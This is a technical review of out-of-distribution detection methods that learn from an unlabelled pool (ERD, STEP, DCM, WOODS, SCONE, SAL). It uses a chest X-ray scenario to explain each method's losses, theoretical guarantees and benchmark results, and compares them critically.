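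MCD's margin of 1.2 causes a further problem when unknown inputs are rare, because it applies to the average of d over the whole pool. With 100 classes, d can be at most ln 100, or about 4.6. In a pool of 9,000 known and 500 unknown images, the unknown ones can contribute at most 0.24 to the average, so the known images must contribute the rest. Yu and Aizawa's results fit this explanation. When the pool contained 9,000 images of each kind, d averaged 0.05 on known images. With only 500 unknown images, it averaged 1.08, and the detection error rose from 0.7% to 3.8%. Detection error here is the lowest achievable average of the two error rates. It was still lower than that of either earlier detector in the comparison.

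### How ERD works

ERD drops the shared network and the special loss. It trains several separate classifiers in the ordinary way, but on partly false labels:

1. Train a classifier on the labelled training set.
2. Choose one of the known classes and give its label to every input in the pool.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the classifier on the training set and the relabelled pool together.
4. During fine-tuning, track the copy's accuracy on a validation set of labelled known inputs that are in neither the training set nor the pool. After at least one epoch, stop when this accuracy starts to fall, and keep the version at the peak.
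5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with a different class label for each copy.
6. Score each input by how much the copies' predictions differ.

In the hospital, the first copy might learn to label every X-ray from this week "pneumonia", the second "collapsed lung", and the third "healthy". Each copy should then repeat the label it learned when given an X-ray of the new disease. For an ordinary pneumonia X-ray, all three should answer "pneumonia" if fine-tuning stopped in time.

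The difference between two copies is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their class probabilities. It runs from 0 for identical predictions to 1 for predictions with no overlap. For K copies with outputs f₁ to f_K, the score is the average over all pairs:

score(x) = 2 / (K(K − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} ½ · ‖f_i(x) − f_j(x)‖₁

Suppose that three copies give an X-ray the following probabilities of pneumonia, a collapsed lung and good health.

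| Copy trained with the pool label | X-ray of the new disease | X-ray of ordinary pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.95, 0.03, 0.02 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.10, 0.85, 0.05 | 0.85, 0.12, 0.03 |
| Healthy | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 | 0.88, 0.04, 0.08 |

For the new disease the pairwise distances are 0.80, 0.80 and 0.75, so the score is 0.78. For pneumonia they are 0.10, 0.07 and 0.08, and the score is 0.08.

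Plain ensembles usually average their members' predictions and take the entropy of the result. With that score, ERD had an average AUROC of 0.77 over six pairs of datasets, against 0.94 with the pairwise distance. With CIFAR-100 known and SVHN unknown, the AUROC was 0.36 with entropy and 1.00 with the pairwise distance. A likely reason is that when five copies each put all their probability on a different class, their average has an entropy of only ln 5, or about 1.6. A known image can have a higher entropy if all the copies spread their probability over many of the 100 classes. Plain ensembles did slightly better with entropy, because their members differ too little for the pairwise distance to help.

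### Why the arbitrary label sticks to unknown inputs first

Most known inputs in the pool receive a wrong label, and a large network could memorise all of these errors. If it did, the copies would disagree on the entire pool. To avoid this, ERD relies on the order in which a network learns the labels.

In the experiment with five known CIFAR-10 classes, the training set has 4,000 correctly labelled images of each class, and the pool has about 500 more of each. Suppose the arbitrary label is "cat". The network then trains on 4,000 aeroplanes labelled "aeroplane" and about 500 labelled "cat". Learning from the first group pulls its predictions for the second towards "aeroplane", so it can fit the wrong labels only by learning details specific to individual images, which takes longer. The pool also has 2,500 images from unknown classes, all labelled "cat". The network can fit these by learning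 a general pattern, because no training image of those classes has any other label.

Learning curves in the paper show this order on every pair of datasets. A copy usually gave far OOD images the arbitrary label within one epoch. Known images in the pool took much longer, and near OOD images fell in between. With five CIFAR-10 classes unknown, validation accuracy began to fall around the eighth epoch, before the copies had fitted all of the unknown images. Stopping there limits how many known images are wrongly flagged, but leaves some unknown ones undetected.

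Validation accuracy shows when to stop training because a network that starts labelling aeroplanes in the pool "cat" will also mislabel those in the validation set. Measuring it takes only labelled known images, so ERD needs neither the labelled outliers that MCD used nor the value of π that nnPU requires. But validation accuracy can't show whether the copies have learned enough about the unknown inputs. The original classifier also does well on the validation set, though it has learned nothing from the pool, so each copy trains for at least one epoch before stopping.

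### The proof and its assumptions

The 2020 version of the paper gave a condition for keeping false alarms low, but no theorem. The condition is that all sufficiently accurate classifiers in the permitted family make their errors in roughly the same places, for example near the boundary between two classes. Otherwise, five classifiers that are each wrong on 5% of known inputs could disagree on 25% of them if their errors never coincided. The family must also not be too simple. With only straight-line boundaries, it might be unable to give the unknown inputs a label of their own, and the classifiers would agree on them.

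The revised version contains Proposition 3.1, which states that early stopping can achieve the desired result in a simple model. It applies to a training set and relabelled pool that together contain n inputs in k clusters, under these assumptions:

- Every input lies within a distance ε of the centre of its cluster, and clusters with different majority labels have centres at least 2ε apart.
- The clusters are balanced, meaning that their sizes are all within constant factors of n/k.
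- At most a fraction ρ of each cluster consists of known pool inputs with a wrong label.
- Unknown inputs occur only in clusters whose majority label is the arbitrary one.
- The network has two layers and a large number of hidden units. Gradient descent on the squared error trains the first layer from random weights, while the second layer stays fixed.

The proposition also requires ρ ≤ δ/8, where δ is a constant no larger than 2 divided by one less than the number of classes. The radius ε must be at most a constant multiple of δλ²/k². λ is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix computed from the cluster centres, and it is close to zero when some centres point in nearly the same direction.

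Then, after some number of training steps, the network gives the correct label to every known input in the training set and the pool, and the arbitrary label to every unknown input. This holds with probability at least 1 − 3/k¹⁰⁰ − k·e^(−100d) over the random starting weights, where d is the number of features in an input. Two such networks with different arbitrary labels would agree on all known inputs and disagree on all unknown ones. The result also covers fresh inputs within ε of a cluster centre, so it supports using the networks on held-out inputs. It follows directly from an earlier theorem by Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak on training with noisy labels.

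The experiments fall well outside these assumptions. With five known classes, δ can be at most 0.5, so ρ can be at most 6.25%. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, 500 of the 4,500 known images in a typical class have the wrong label, which is 11%. With the 50 known classes of the CIFAR-100 experiment, the limit on ρ is about 0.5%. The networks also have 20 layers, all trainable, and start from a trained classifier instead of random weights. The proposition proves that a right moment exists, but not that validation accuracy peaks at that moment.

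Classes are unbalanced when a disease is new and rare, but Țifrea and colleagues found that ERD still works when each unknown class has far fewer images than each known one. ERD depends more on known and unknown images forming separate clusters. If X-rays of a new disease lie among those of familiar ones, the training labels contradict the arbitrary label on both, and early stopping ends training before the network fits the arbitrary label to either.

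### Results on unseen classes

In the main experiments, half the classes of a dataset are known and the other half are unknown. ERD uses three copies of a small network, ResNet20, and a pool of 5,000 images, half of them unknown. The binary classifier in the table is regularised against memorisation, and the plain ensemble has five members. All AUROC values are for fresh images.

| Dataset split into known and unknown classes | ERD | Binary classifier | Plain ensemble |
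|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

The binary classifier beat the plain ensemble only on CIFAR-10, so access to the pool does not guarantee a better detector. ERD beat both on all three datasets and also beat outlier exposure. Its advantage over the plain ensemble was large on CIFAR-10 but only 0.03 on the other two.

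Even with the higher scores, a user who wants to catch nearly every unknown input would get many false alarms. On CIFAR-10, TNR@95 was 0.57 for ERD and 0.39 for the plain ensemble. To catch 95% of images from the new classes, ERD would therefore have to flag 43% of the known images, and the plain ensemble 61%.

Țifrea and colleagues gave ERD a smaller network than most of the methods they compared it with. With a larger network and five copies, its AUROC on the CIFAR-10 split rose to 0.94, while the plain ensemble stayed at 0.80. A slower variant, ERD++, trains each copy from random weights for 100 epochs. With three copies, it scored 0.94 on CIFAR-10 and 0.84 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.89 and 0.81 for standard ERD with two copies. Changing the arbitrary labels changed the results by at most about 0.01. Fine-tuning took about five minutes on two GPUs.

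Pretraining on a large dataset can also improve near OOD detection, without a pool. A transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a very large image collection, scored 0.97 on the CIFAR-10 split and 0.90 on the CIFAR-100 split, compared with 0.93 and 0.82 for a five-copy ERD. However, ImageNet-21k includes the CIFAR classes, so the transformer had already been trained on examples of the "unknown" ones. On house numbers, which ImageNet-21k doesn't cover in this way, the transformer scored 0.89 and ERD scored 0.95.

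Choi and colleagues, whose method also learns from a pool, later reported AUROC values 1.9 and 2.9 percentage points above the previous state of the art on near OOD tasks.

### Changing the pool

In the strictly transductive setting, ERD's average scores are unchanged, but its TNR@95 changes on some datasets. It rises from 0.74 to 0.79 on the SVHN split and falls from 0.44 to 0.36 on the CIFAR-100 split. The fall may come from copies that had begun to memorise wrong labels on known images, since the training set has only 400 images of each of the 50 known classes to counteract those labels.

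ERD performs moderately worse with a smaller pool. When Țifrea and colleagues cut the CIFAR-10 pool from 5,000 images to 1,000, keeping half the images unknown, the AUROC on the pool fell from 0.93 to 0.87. On the SVHN and CIFAR-100 splits, it changed by only 0.01. ERD also performed well over a broad range of unknown shares, but it needs at least a few examples from the new classes. If there are too few, they have little influence on training, and validation accuracy may peak before the copies have learned anything about them. Țifrea and colleagues therefore advise against using ERD to find very rare outliers. They also consider it unsuitable for real-time detection, because the ensemble needs a pool to learn from first.

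To test what happens when unknown inputs change after fitting, they fitted ERD on clean images of five unknown CIFAR-10 classes and then tested it on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images of the same classes. The average AUROC was 0.93 with mild corruption and 0.91 with severe corruption, against 0.82 and 0.85 for the plain ensemble. This is a fairly gentle test, because corruption makes the unknown images less like the clean known ones. It doesn't show how ERD would handle an unknown class it wasn't fitted on.

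ERD also detects changes that involve no new classes. When the unknown images were mildly corrupted pictures of the known classes, its average AUROC was 0.96, and the plain ensemble's was 0.68. It also partly separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-10v2, a second collection that its makers meant to follow the same distribution. ERD's AUROC on this task was 0.76, and ERD++'s was 0.91. Țifrea and colleagues present these results as successes on a difficult benchmark, but note that users may not want to flag every shifted image, since the classifier may still label it correctly.

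### The medical benchmark

ERD's motivating example is a new disease in chest X-rays, and a public benchmark tests almost exactly that. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) defines three kinds of unknown input. The first is unrelated to the task, such as a photograph or a hand X-ray given to a chest X-ray classifier. The second is an image of the right body part taken or prepared incorrectly, for instance from the wrong angle. The third is a correctly taken image of a condition absent from training. For frontal chest X-rays, the classifier learned ten conditions, and the unseen ones were an enlarged heart, nodules, masses and collapsed lungs.

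Cao and colleagues tested established detectors, most of which used labelled examples of unknown inputs for training or for setting thresholds. Many detected the first two kinds of unknown input well, but none was significantly more accurate than guessing on unseen conditions in chest X-rays.

ERD's AUROC averaged 0.91 across all the scenarios that Țifrea and colleagues ran, compared with 0.85 for the best earlier method. ERD used no labelled unknown images, but half the images in its pool were unknown, and it was evaluated on that same pool. Its AUROC varied widely between scenarios, as results for a five-copy ERD show.

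| Known images | Unknown images | AUROC | TNR@95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from the side | Other views, and X-rays of children | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Retinal photographs | Retinal photographs from a glaucoma dataset | 0.91 | 0.73 |
| Chest X-rays from the side | Four unseen conditions | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Chest X-rays from the front | Four unseen conditions | 0.46 | 0.04 |

On frontal X-rays, ERD detected unseen conditions no better than chance. Catching 95% of them would require flagging 96% of the familiar ones. ERD++ did no better, with an AUROC of 0.50. The result on side views was more useful but still weak. The retinal result looks stronger, but the known and unknown photographs come from different collections, so ERD may have detected differences in cameras or image processing as well as disease.

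When Țifrea and colleagues averaged results over only the scenarios with unseen conditions, a two-copy ERD still outperformed the earlier methods, though all the methods did much worse than on the full benchmark. The frontal X-rays may not form the proposition's separate clusters. A small nodule changes a tiny part of the image, and the rest looks like thousands of training X-rays with correct labels.

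### When few known inputs have labels

ERD needs a large labelled training set to counteract the wrong labels. STEP, which Zhou and colleagues introduced in 2021, needs only 250 labelled CIFAR-10 images or 400 labelled CIFAR-100 images. The other training images go into the unlabelled pool with the unknown images.

STEP begins with contrastive learning, which trains a network to give two altered copies of one image similar features and to give different images different features. This training needs no labels, so it can use the whole pool. An existing detector would compare each image with the nearest class centre using the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how the features vary together. That adjustment is unreliable when it is estimated from 250 images, so STEP uses the distance only between close neighbours. It links each image to its 12 nearest neighbours and learns a linear projection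 that keeps linked images close while pushing random pairs apart. An image's score is its distance from the nearest class centre after the projection.

On four sets of outliers, STEP's AUROC ranged from 0.96 to nearly 1.00 with CIFAR-10 as the known data and from 0.94 to nearly 1.00 with CIFAR-100. Without labelled outliers, it beat MCD in most cases, even when MCD had them. Much of the performance came from the contrastive features. On two of the CIFAR-10 tests, the Mahalanobis distance alone scored 0.91 and 0.93, compared with 0.96 and 0.99 for the full method. Pushing random pairs apart without holding neighbours together reduced both scores to about 0.80.

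Zhou and colleagues also fitted STEP on one set of outliers and tested it on another, and its performance stayed high. In their main example, though, the two sets were resized and cropped versions of images from the same collection. All the outliers were also far OOD, so the experiments don't show whether 250 labels are enough to find a new class that resembles the known ones.

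## Training one classifier with a penalty on the whole pool

ERD trains several networks and measures how far they disagree. Data-Driven Confidence Minimization (DCM), by Choi and colleagues, needs only one classifier and penalises its confidence on every pool input, including the known ones. Training on the labelled set restores much of the classifier's confidence on known inputs, while its confidence on unknown inputs stays low. An earlier version of the work, *Conservative Prediction via Transductive Confidence Minimization*, called the method transductive confidence minimization.

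### The loss and its optimum

DCM starts from a classifier already trained on the labelled images. It then fine-tunes this classifier on the training set and the pool together, to minimise

E_train[−log f_y(x)] + λ · E_pool[−(1/C) · Σ_c log f_c(x)]

Here f_c(x) is the probability the classifier assigns to class c, y is the correct class and C is the number of classes. The first term is the usual classification loss, which is lowest when the correct class has probability 1. The second term is lowest when all C classes have the same probability. Its weight, λ, is 0.5 by default.

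Suppose that both terms act on a known input whose correct class is certain. Together they work like the ordinary loss with a blended label, in which the correct class has probability

(1 + λ/C) / (1 + λ)

and the other classes share the rest equally. The loss is lowest when the classifier's probabilities match this blend. With ten classes and λ = 0.5, the correct class gets 1.05/1.5, or 0.70. Only the second term acts on an unknown input, so each class gets 0.10. Any threshold between 0.10 and 0.70 on the top probability then separates the two kinds of input.

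This derivation, which follows Choi and colleagues, gives the penalty its full weight on known inputs. But known inputs make up only 1 − π of the pool, so the penalty's weight on them should be λ(1 − π). If half the pool is known, the top probability is 1.025/1.25, or 0.82, for known inputs and still 0.10 for unknown inputs.

The same reasoning applies where known and unknown inputs overlap. If r is the ratio of the pool's density to the training set's, the penalty has weight λr, and the top probability is (1 + λr/C)/(1 + λr). This probability falls as r rises, so an ideal DCM classifier ranks inputs in the same order as the density ratio, which is the best possible ranking. In the earlier example with known inputs from N(0, 1), unknown inputs from N(2, 1) and π = 0.1, the top probability would be 0.72 at x = 0, 0.70 at x = 1 and 0.32 at x = 3. A different λ would change these values but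 not their order, which may be why λ made a negligible difference to AUROC in the experiments.

The ranking is right only if every known input has one clear label. If half the pool is known and two diagnoses fit a familiar X-ray equally well, the classifier's top probability for that X-ray would be 0.42. An X-ray with one clear diagnosis would score that low only in a region where about 86% of the pool's X-rays showed the new disease. DCM may therefore flag hard cases along with new ones. A hospital might accept that, since a doctor should look at both.

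The optimum for unknown inputs is 0.10 however rare they are. But if π is 0.01, they account for only about 1% of the penalty, so fitting them does little to reduce it.

### What the guarantees assume

By Proposition 4.1, the ideal classifier's top probability never exceeds the true probability of the most likely class for any input in the training set or the pool. The classifier is underconfident by design, on known inputs as well as unknown ones. For example, if 90% of X-rays with a certain appearance show pneumonia, the classifier would give pneumonia a probability of 0.63 with ten classes and λ = 0.5.

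Proposition 4.2 assumes that each input has one correct label, that the classifier's output changes smoothly with the input, and that small neighbourhoods around known pool inputs don't overlap those around unknown ones. Under these assumptions, if the loss is close enough to its minimum, the classifier gives every input near a known pool input a higher top probability than every input near an unknown one. The result also covers new inputs, provided they are near inputs in the pool.

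The proof shows how close the loss must be. With N inputs, it has to be within

(1/2N) · ((C − 1) / ((1 + λ)C))²

of the minimum. For ten classes, λ = 0.5 and 6,000 images, this is 0.00003, and ten epochs of ordinary fine-tuning are unlikely to get there. The neighbourhoods also have to be small. The gap in top probability is at most 0.60, so a fresh input must lie within 0.30/K of a pool input, where K limits how much the classifier's probabilities can change per unit of distance. To separate near OOD inputs, a network has to change its output over short distances. K is then large and the neighbourhoods are tiny.

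The full statement in the appendix makes the stronger assumption that every known input in the pool is also in the training set. In the experiments, as in the hospital, the two sets contain different images. A flexible network can then memorise the training images with full confidence and assign equal probability to every class for each pool image. For a known input with full penalty weight, the two terms add up to about 1.91 at the intended optimum and 1.15 with memorisation. Minimising the loss would therefore give known and unknown pool images the same score.

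DCM limits memorisation by fine-tuning for only ten epochs at a low learning rate and by randomly flipping and cropping the images. Some memorisation seems to remain, because the method does worse when it scores the same pool it was trained on. In one test, the known images came from CIFAR-100 and the unknown ones from LSUN, a collection of scenes. When DCM caught 95% of the unknown images, it also flagged 1.6% of the known images in a fresh test set, but 9.3% when the test set was also the pool. With unknown images from TinyImageNet, a collection of object photographs, the figures were 7.8% and 16.3%. With images of house numbers as the unknowns, the two figures barely differed. Choi and colleagues attribute the worse results on the pool to the penalty being applied to the known test images.

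*Conservative Prediction via Transductive Confidence Minimization*, the earlier version of the work, claims in its abstract to detect any input sufficiently different from the training examples, whatever its distribution. In the later version, Choi and colleagues limit the guarantee to inputs that the pool represents, and note that each new test distribution requires separate fine-tuning.

### Limits in place of a fixed penalty

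DCM's λ stays the same even if false alarms rise or classification suffers. WOODS, which Katz-Samuels and colleagues published a year before DCM, sets a limit on each. The name stands for "wild OOD detection sans supervision". WOODS minimises the share of the pool that the detector accepts as known, subject to two constraints:

- The detector flags at most a share α of the training inputs.
- The average classification loss on the training set is at most τ.

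The second constraint, on classification, lets one network both classify inputs and detect unknown ones. Without it, this is the procedure that Blanchard and colleagues analysed in 2010.

The number of accepted inputs changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. WOODS replaces it with a smooth function of the *energy*,

E(x) = −log Σ_c e^(z_c(x))

where z_c is the network's raw output for class c, before conversion into a probability. Large outputs give low energy. The detector accepts an input if its energy is negative, and the smooth version counts the input as

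1 / (1 + e^(w·E(x)))

of an accepted one, where training sets the slope w. With w = 1, an input with an energy of −2 counts as 0.88 and one with an energy of 2 counts as 0.12. The published formula has the opposite sign, which works only if w is negative.

WOODS enforces the limits with the augmented Lagrangian method, which turns each limit into an adjustable penalty. Let u be the amount by which the smoothed false-alarm rate exceeds α. The method adds v·u + (β/2)·u² to the loss, where v and β are positive numbers that change during training. Once the rate is far enough below the limit, the term becomes constant and no longer affects training. The classification limit has a term of the same form.

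Suppose v = 1, β = 10, α = 0.05 and the false-alarm rate is 8%. One more percentage point of false alarms then raises the training objective as much as accepting 1.3 more points of the pool. With π = 0.1, flagging another 1% of known inputs removes only 0.9 points of the pool from the accepted share, so the objective rises overall. If v were too low, the network would flag more known inputs than the limit allows. At the end of each epoch, WOODS raises v in proportion to the excess. If the excess is above a tolerance of 0.05, it also multiplies β by 1.1 or 1.5. In the experiments, α was 0.05 and τ was twice the original classifier's loss, and the false-alarm rate settled at its limit, within the tolerance.

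Katz-Samuels and colleagues prove a version of the 2010 theorem for the smoothed rates. The theorem carries over because the smoothed shares of accepted and flagged inputs always add up to 1, as the exact shares do. The bounds on misses and false alarms keep their earlier form, and a third bound, proved for two known classes, keeps the classification loss close to τ. The error terms now depend on the network's Rademacher complexity, which measures how well it can fit random labels, instead of the VC dimension. Large networks can fit random labels perfectly, so their error terms need not shrink as the samples grow. Katz-Samuels and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that parts of their training, such as a penalty on large weights and a low learning rate, may limit memorisation. They also conjecture that having to classify well restrains the detector, but the proof covers neither of these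 ideas.

In the experiments, Katz-Samuels and colleagues used labelled unknown images to validate WOODS, an advantage the hospital wouldn't have. They also describe an alternative that doesn't need those labels. It sets every candidate's threshold at the same false-alarm rate, then chooses the candidate that accepts the fewest inputs from a held-out part of the pool. The 2010 theorem also covers this choice, and the bound is much tighter when there are only a few candidates.

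### How WOODS depends on its pool

The main experiments used CIFAR-100 as the known data and five other image collections as the unknown, with π = 0.1. WOODS missed an average of 11.5% of unknown images while accepting 95% of known ones. The best detector without a pool, which used the Mahalanobis distance, missed 59.6%. WOODS's miss rate ranged from 0.4% on one collection of scenes to 37.9% on another, Places365. Classification accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 74.8%.

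Katz-Samuels and colleagues also trained a classifier with outlier exposure on the same pool. Outlier exposure uses the same loss as DCM but normally applies it to an auxiliary dataset, so this was in effect an early test of DCM. The classifier missed 18.9% of unknown images, and its accuracy fell to 71.7%.

Another experiment varied π, with the unknown images drawn from a collection of 300,000 random pictures. The table shows the percentage of unknown images missed when the detector accepted 95% of the known ones.

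| Unknown share | CIFAR-10, WOODS | CIFAR-10, DCM's loss | CIFAR-100, WOODS | CIFAR-100, DCM's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 24.4 | 33.7 | 62.5 | 75.3 |
| 0.1 | 19.8 | 30.7 | 55.5 | 72.2 |
| 0.2 | 16.0 | 24.9 | 49.9 | 65.4 |
| 0.5 | 11.8 | 16.3 | 45.0 | 53.7 |
| 1.0 | 10.0 | 10.4 | 45.6 | 44.3 |

Both methods generally do worse as unknown inputs become rarer, but WOODS's performance drops less. Its advantage disappears when the whole pool is unknown, probably because there are no known inputs to protect. When CIFAR-100 is the known data and only 5% of the pool is unknown, even WOODS misses most of the unknown images.

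Whether the pool contains the kind of unknown input being tested matters even more. With π = 0.1 and house numbers in the pool, WOODS missed 0.5% of house numbers. With the random pictures in the pool instead, it missed 71.7% of the house numbers. The original classifier's energy score, which uses no pool, missed 85.8%, and the Mahalanobis distance missed only 57.5%.

A variant called WOODS-alt replaces the energy with the output of a small extra network, which learns only to separate the training set from the pool. It missed 7.8% of unknown images in the main experiments, compared with 11.5% for WOODS. But without a pool, the extra network would be no better than guessing, whereas the energy already detects some unknown inputs. Katz-Samuels and colleagues therefore expected WOODS to perform better when the unknown inputs change, and saw this in some experiments.

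WOODS may also flag familiar diseases on X-rays from a new scanner, because the known inputs in its pool then no longer match the training set. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (Bai, Canal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with SCONE, a method for pools that contain familiar inputs, known classes under changed conditions, and unknown inputs. SCONE keeps WOODS's objective but requires the energy of training inputs to be below a negative margin instead of merely below zero. This moves training inputs further from the boundary, so similar inputs from the new scanner can fall on the known side, and the classifier can still diagnose them. SCONE assumes that the changed X-rays are closer to the training set than X-rays of a new disease are, which may not hold if the disease shows only in small details.

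### DCM compared with WOODS

Choi and colleagues found the opposite ranking to the early test of DCM's loss. Their pool had 5,000 known and 1,000 unknown images, and they tested on a separate set of the same size. The table gives averages over four far OOD collections, with CIFAR-100 as the known data. False alarms are known images flagged when the detector catches 95% of unknown ones, so the false-alarm column isn't comparable with the miss rates above.

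| Detector | AUROC | False alarms | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability, no pool | 0.703 | 72.1% | 73.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance, no pool | 0.916 | 37.3% | 73.9% |
| WOODS | 0.980 | 12.9% | 72.7% |
| DCM, scored by top probability | 0.992 | 2.6% | 71.2% |
| DCM, scored by energy | 0.995 | 1.3% | 71.2% |

One pair of datasets appears in both papers, with CIFAR-100 known and house numbers unknown. DCM's loss had an AUROC of 0.996 in each, while WOODS had 0.999 in the WOODS paper and 0.986 in the later one, so the ranking reversed because WOODS did worse. Katz-Samuels and colleagues tried several settings of the Lagrangian method and had labelled unknown images for validation, while Choi and colleagues ran WOODS with default settings. The training sets, the pools and the share of unknown inputs also differed. Both losses work well on far OOD inputs, but these results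 don't show that either is better in general.

On CIFAR-10, DCM scored an AUROC of 0.996 and WOODS averaged 0.994, with results between 0.992 and 0.995 on the four collections. A summary table in Choi and colleagues overstates the gap by giving WOODS 0.948.

With a different network, DCM and ERD were also nearly equal on far OOD inputs. On CIFAR-100, both had an AUROC of 0.991 when DCM used the top probability as its score, and DCM reached 0.993 with the energy score. DCM trained one network, compared with three for ERD.

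DCM also worked on ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes of photographs. The pool had 20,000 known and 5,000 unknown images. AUROC was 0.996 when the unknown images showed plants and animals and 0.954 when they showed places. The best results among methods that didn't use a pool were 0.962 and 0.912.

Fine-tuning with the penalty lowered the classifier's accuracy from 73.9% to 71.2% on CIFAR-100, from 94.7% to 93.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.6% to 78.9% on ImageNet-1K. When Choi and colleagues applied the penalty from the start of training instead, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell further, to about 69%. A hospital can avoid this drop in accuracy by keeping the original classifier for diagnosis and using the fine-tuned one only to detect unknown inputs.

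### Known and unknown halves of CIFAR-100

Near OOD inputs are a harder test of the assumption that known and unknown inputs occupy separate neighbourhoods. For example, splitting CIFAR-100 in half by class number makes maple trees and lions known, and oak trees and tigers unknown. Choi and colleagues ran this test and the equivalent one on CIFAR-10, with a pool of 2,500 known and 500 unknown images. The CIFAR-100 pool therefore had about ten images per unknown class.

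The table shows their AUROC values beside those that Țifrea and colleagues had reported for the same splits. The first row compares a single classifier with an ensemble of five.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, Choi et al. | CIFAR-10, Țifrea et al. | CIFAR-100, Choi et al. | CIFAR-100, Țifrea et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier or ensemble, no pool | 0.757 | 0.80 | 0.754 | 0.78 |
| Binary classifier, training set against pool | 0.718 | 0.85 | 0.610 | 0.66 |
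| ERD | 0.793 | 0.89 | 0.713 | 0.81 |
| DCM, scored by top probability | 0.812 | – | 0.743 | – |

On CIFAR-10, DCM improved on the ordinary classifier by about 0.055. On CIFAR-100 it was 0.011 worse, a difference that could be due to chance, given only five runs. When set to catch 95% of the unknown images, DCM also flagged 67.3% of the known ones, while the ordinary classifier flagged 68.8%. The pool therefore barely helped in the harder test, yet fine-tuning on it reduced classification accuracy from 78.3% to 71.8%, more than twice the loss on the full CIFAR-100.

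DCM's results were also mixed when one CIFAR collection was known and the other unknown. With CIFAR-100 known, DCM raised AUROC from the ordinary classifier's 0.746 to 0.808. With CIFAR-10 known, it raised AUROC only from 0.868 to 0.876, and when set to catch 95% of the unknown images, it flagged 57.5% of the known ones, compared with 45.7% for the ordinary classifier.

The table also shows ERD's AUROC about 0.10 lower in the later tests than in the earlier ones, on both splits. The images can't be the reason, because the detectors without a pool did about as well in both papers, allowing for the advantage of an ensemble. Both papers used three networks for ERD, so the number of networks doesn't explain the difference.

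The networks did differ. Țifrea and colleagues used ResNet20. Choi and colleagues used ResNet-18, which is much larger despite its lower number, and wrongly described it as the network Țifrea and colleagues had used. Size alone is an unlikely cause. A larger network can memorise wrong labels faster, which would hurt ERD, but ERD did better with a larger network in tests by Țifrea and colleagues. The later tests also flipped and cropped images at random, and it is hard to predict how that would affect when ERD stops training.

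The composition of the pool is a more likely explanation. The original pool held 2,500 known and 2,500 unknown images, while the later one held the same number of known images but only a fifth as many unknown ones. The binary classifier, which also learns from the pool, did worse in the later tests too. Choi and colleagues also varied the share of unknown images in the pool, and all the methods that use the pool improved as that share rose.

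The ratio of known to unknown images seems to matter more than the number of unknown images. When Țifrea and colleagues tried a smaller pool, with 500 images of each kind, ERD still reached 0.79 on the CIFAR-100 split. That test used five copies and scored the pool itself, so it isn't an exact comparison. With 2,500 known images and the same 500 unknown ones, each copy has five times as many wrong labels to learn. Training may therefore stop before the copies have learned to treat the unknown images differently. Running ERD on its original network with 2,500 known and 500 unknown images would test this.

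The conflict also affects the claim that DCM is the best method on near OOD inputs. Choi and colleagues report that DCM beats ERD by 1.9 and 2.9 percentage points, but these leads are over their own runs of ERD. ERD's original results, from a pool with five times as many unknown images, are 7 to 8 points higher than DCM's.

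## Filtering out likely unknown inputs before training

DCM and WOODS train on the whole pool, so the known inputs in it conflict with the training labels. SAL (Separate And Learn) first selects the pool inputs that look unknown, then trains a detector on that selection and the training set. Du and colleagues introduced it in 2024 with three theorems about its errors. In one of their tests, 10% of the pool was unknown, compared with about two-thirds of the images SAL selected.

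### How SAL selects its candidates

SAL scores each input by its *loss gradient*. The gradient lists, for every weight in the network, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed. An image that the network already classifies confidently and correctly has a gradient near zero. An unfamiliar image tends to have a longer one, because fitting it would require larger changes to the weights. The method has seven steps:

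1. Train a classifier on the labelled training set.
2. Compute the gradient of each training input with its true label, and average these gradients to get a reference.
3. Give each pool input the label that the classifier predicts for it, compute its gradient with that label, and subtract the reference.
4. Find the direction v along which the resulting vectors extend furthest from zero.
5. Score each pool input by the squared length of its vector along v.
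6. Select the inputs that score above a threshold T, set so that, for example, 95% of known inputs score below it.
7. Train a binary detector to separate the training set from the selected inputs, the *candidates*.

If g_i is the gradient of pool input i and ḡ is the reference, steps 4 and 5 are

v = the unit vector u that maximises Σ_i ⟨u, g_i − ḡ⟩²

score_i = ⟨v, g_i − ḡ⟩²

The vector v is the top singular vector of the matrix of all the pool's vectors. To save computation, Du and colleagues use the gradients of only one layer near the end of the network. Their detector starts as a copy of the trained classifier with one extra output layer, and keeps learning the known classes while learning to detect unknown inputs.

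Suppose a network has only two weights and the pool contains eight known and three unknown inputs. Each of the four vectors in the first row belongs to two of the known inputs.

| Pool inputs | Gradient minus reference | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Eight known | (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1) | 0.5 |
| Unknown A | (4, 3) | 24.5 |
| Unknown B | (3, 4) | 24.5 |
| Unknown C | (2, −2) | 0 |

A and B have the longest vectors, so v points between them, at (0.71, 0.71). A threshold of 1 selects A and B but none of the known inputs. C's vector is nearly three times as long as that of any known input, but it is perpendicular to v, so SAL misses C. In a hospital, SAL could miss a rare new disease in this way if a more common new disease determined v.

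Averaging the scores over several singular vectors might catch such inputs. When Du and colleagues tried this on Textures, a collection of surface patterns, the detector's miss rate rose from 5.7% with one vector to 7.8% with six. But all the unknown images in that pool came from one collection, so the test doesn't cover pools with several kinds of unknown input.

SAL also tends to miss unknown inputs that the classifier labels confidently. It treats the predicted label as correct, and in the network's final layer, the gradient for each class is the image's features multiplied by the error in that class's probability. If the classifier is 99% sure that an X-ray of a new disease shows pneumonia, no error exceeds 0.01, so the gradient is usually small and the filter misses the X-ray.

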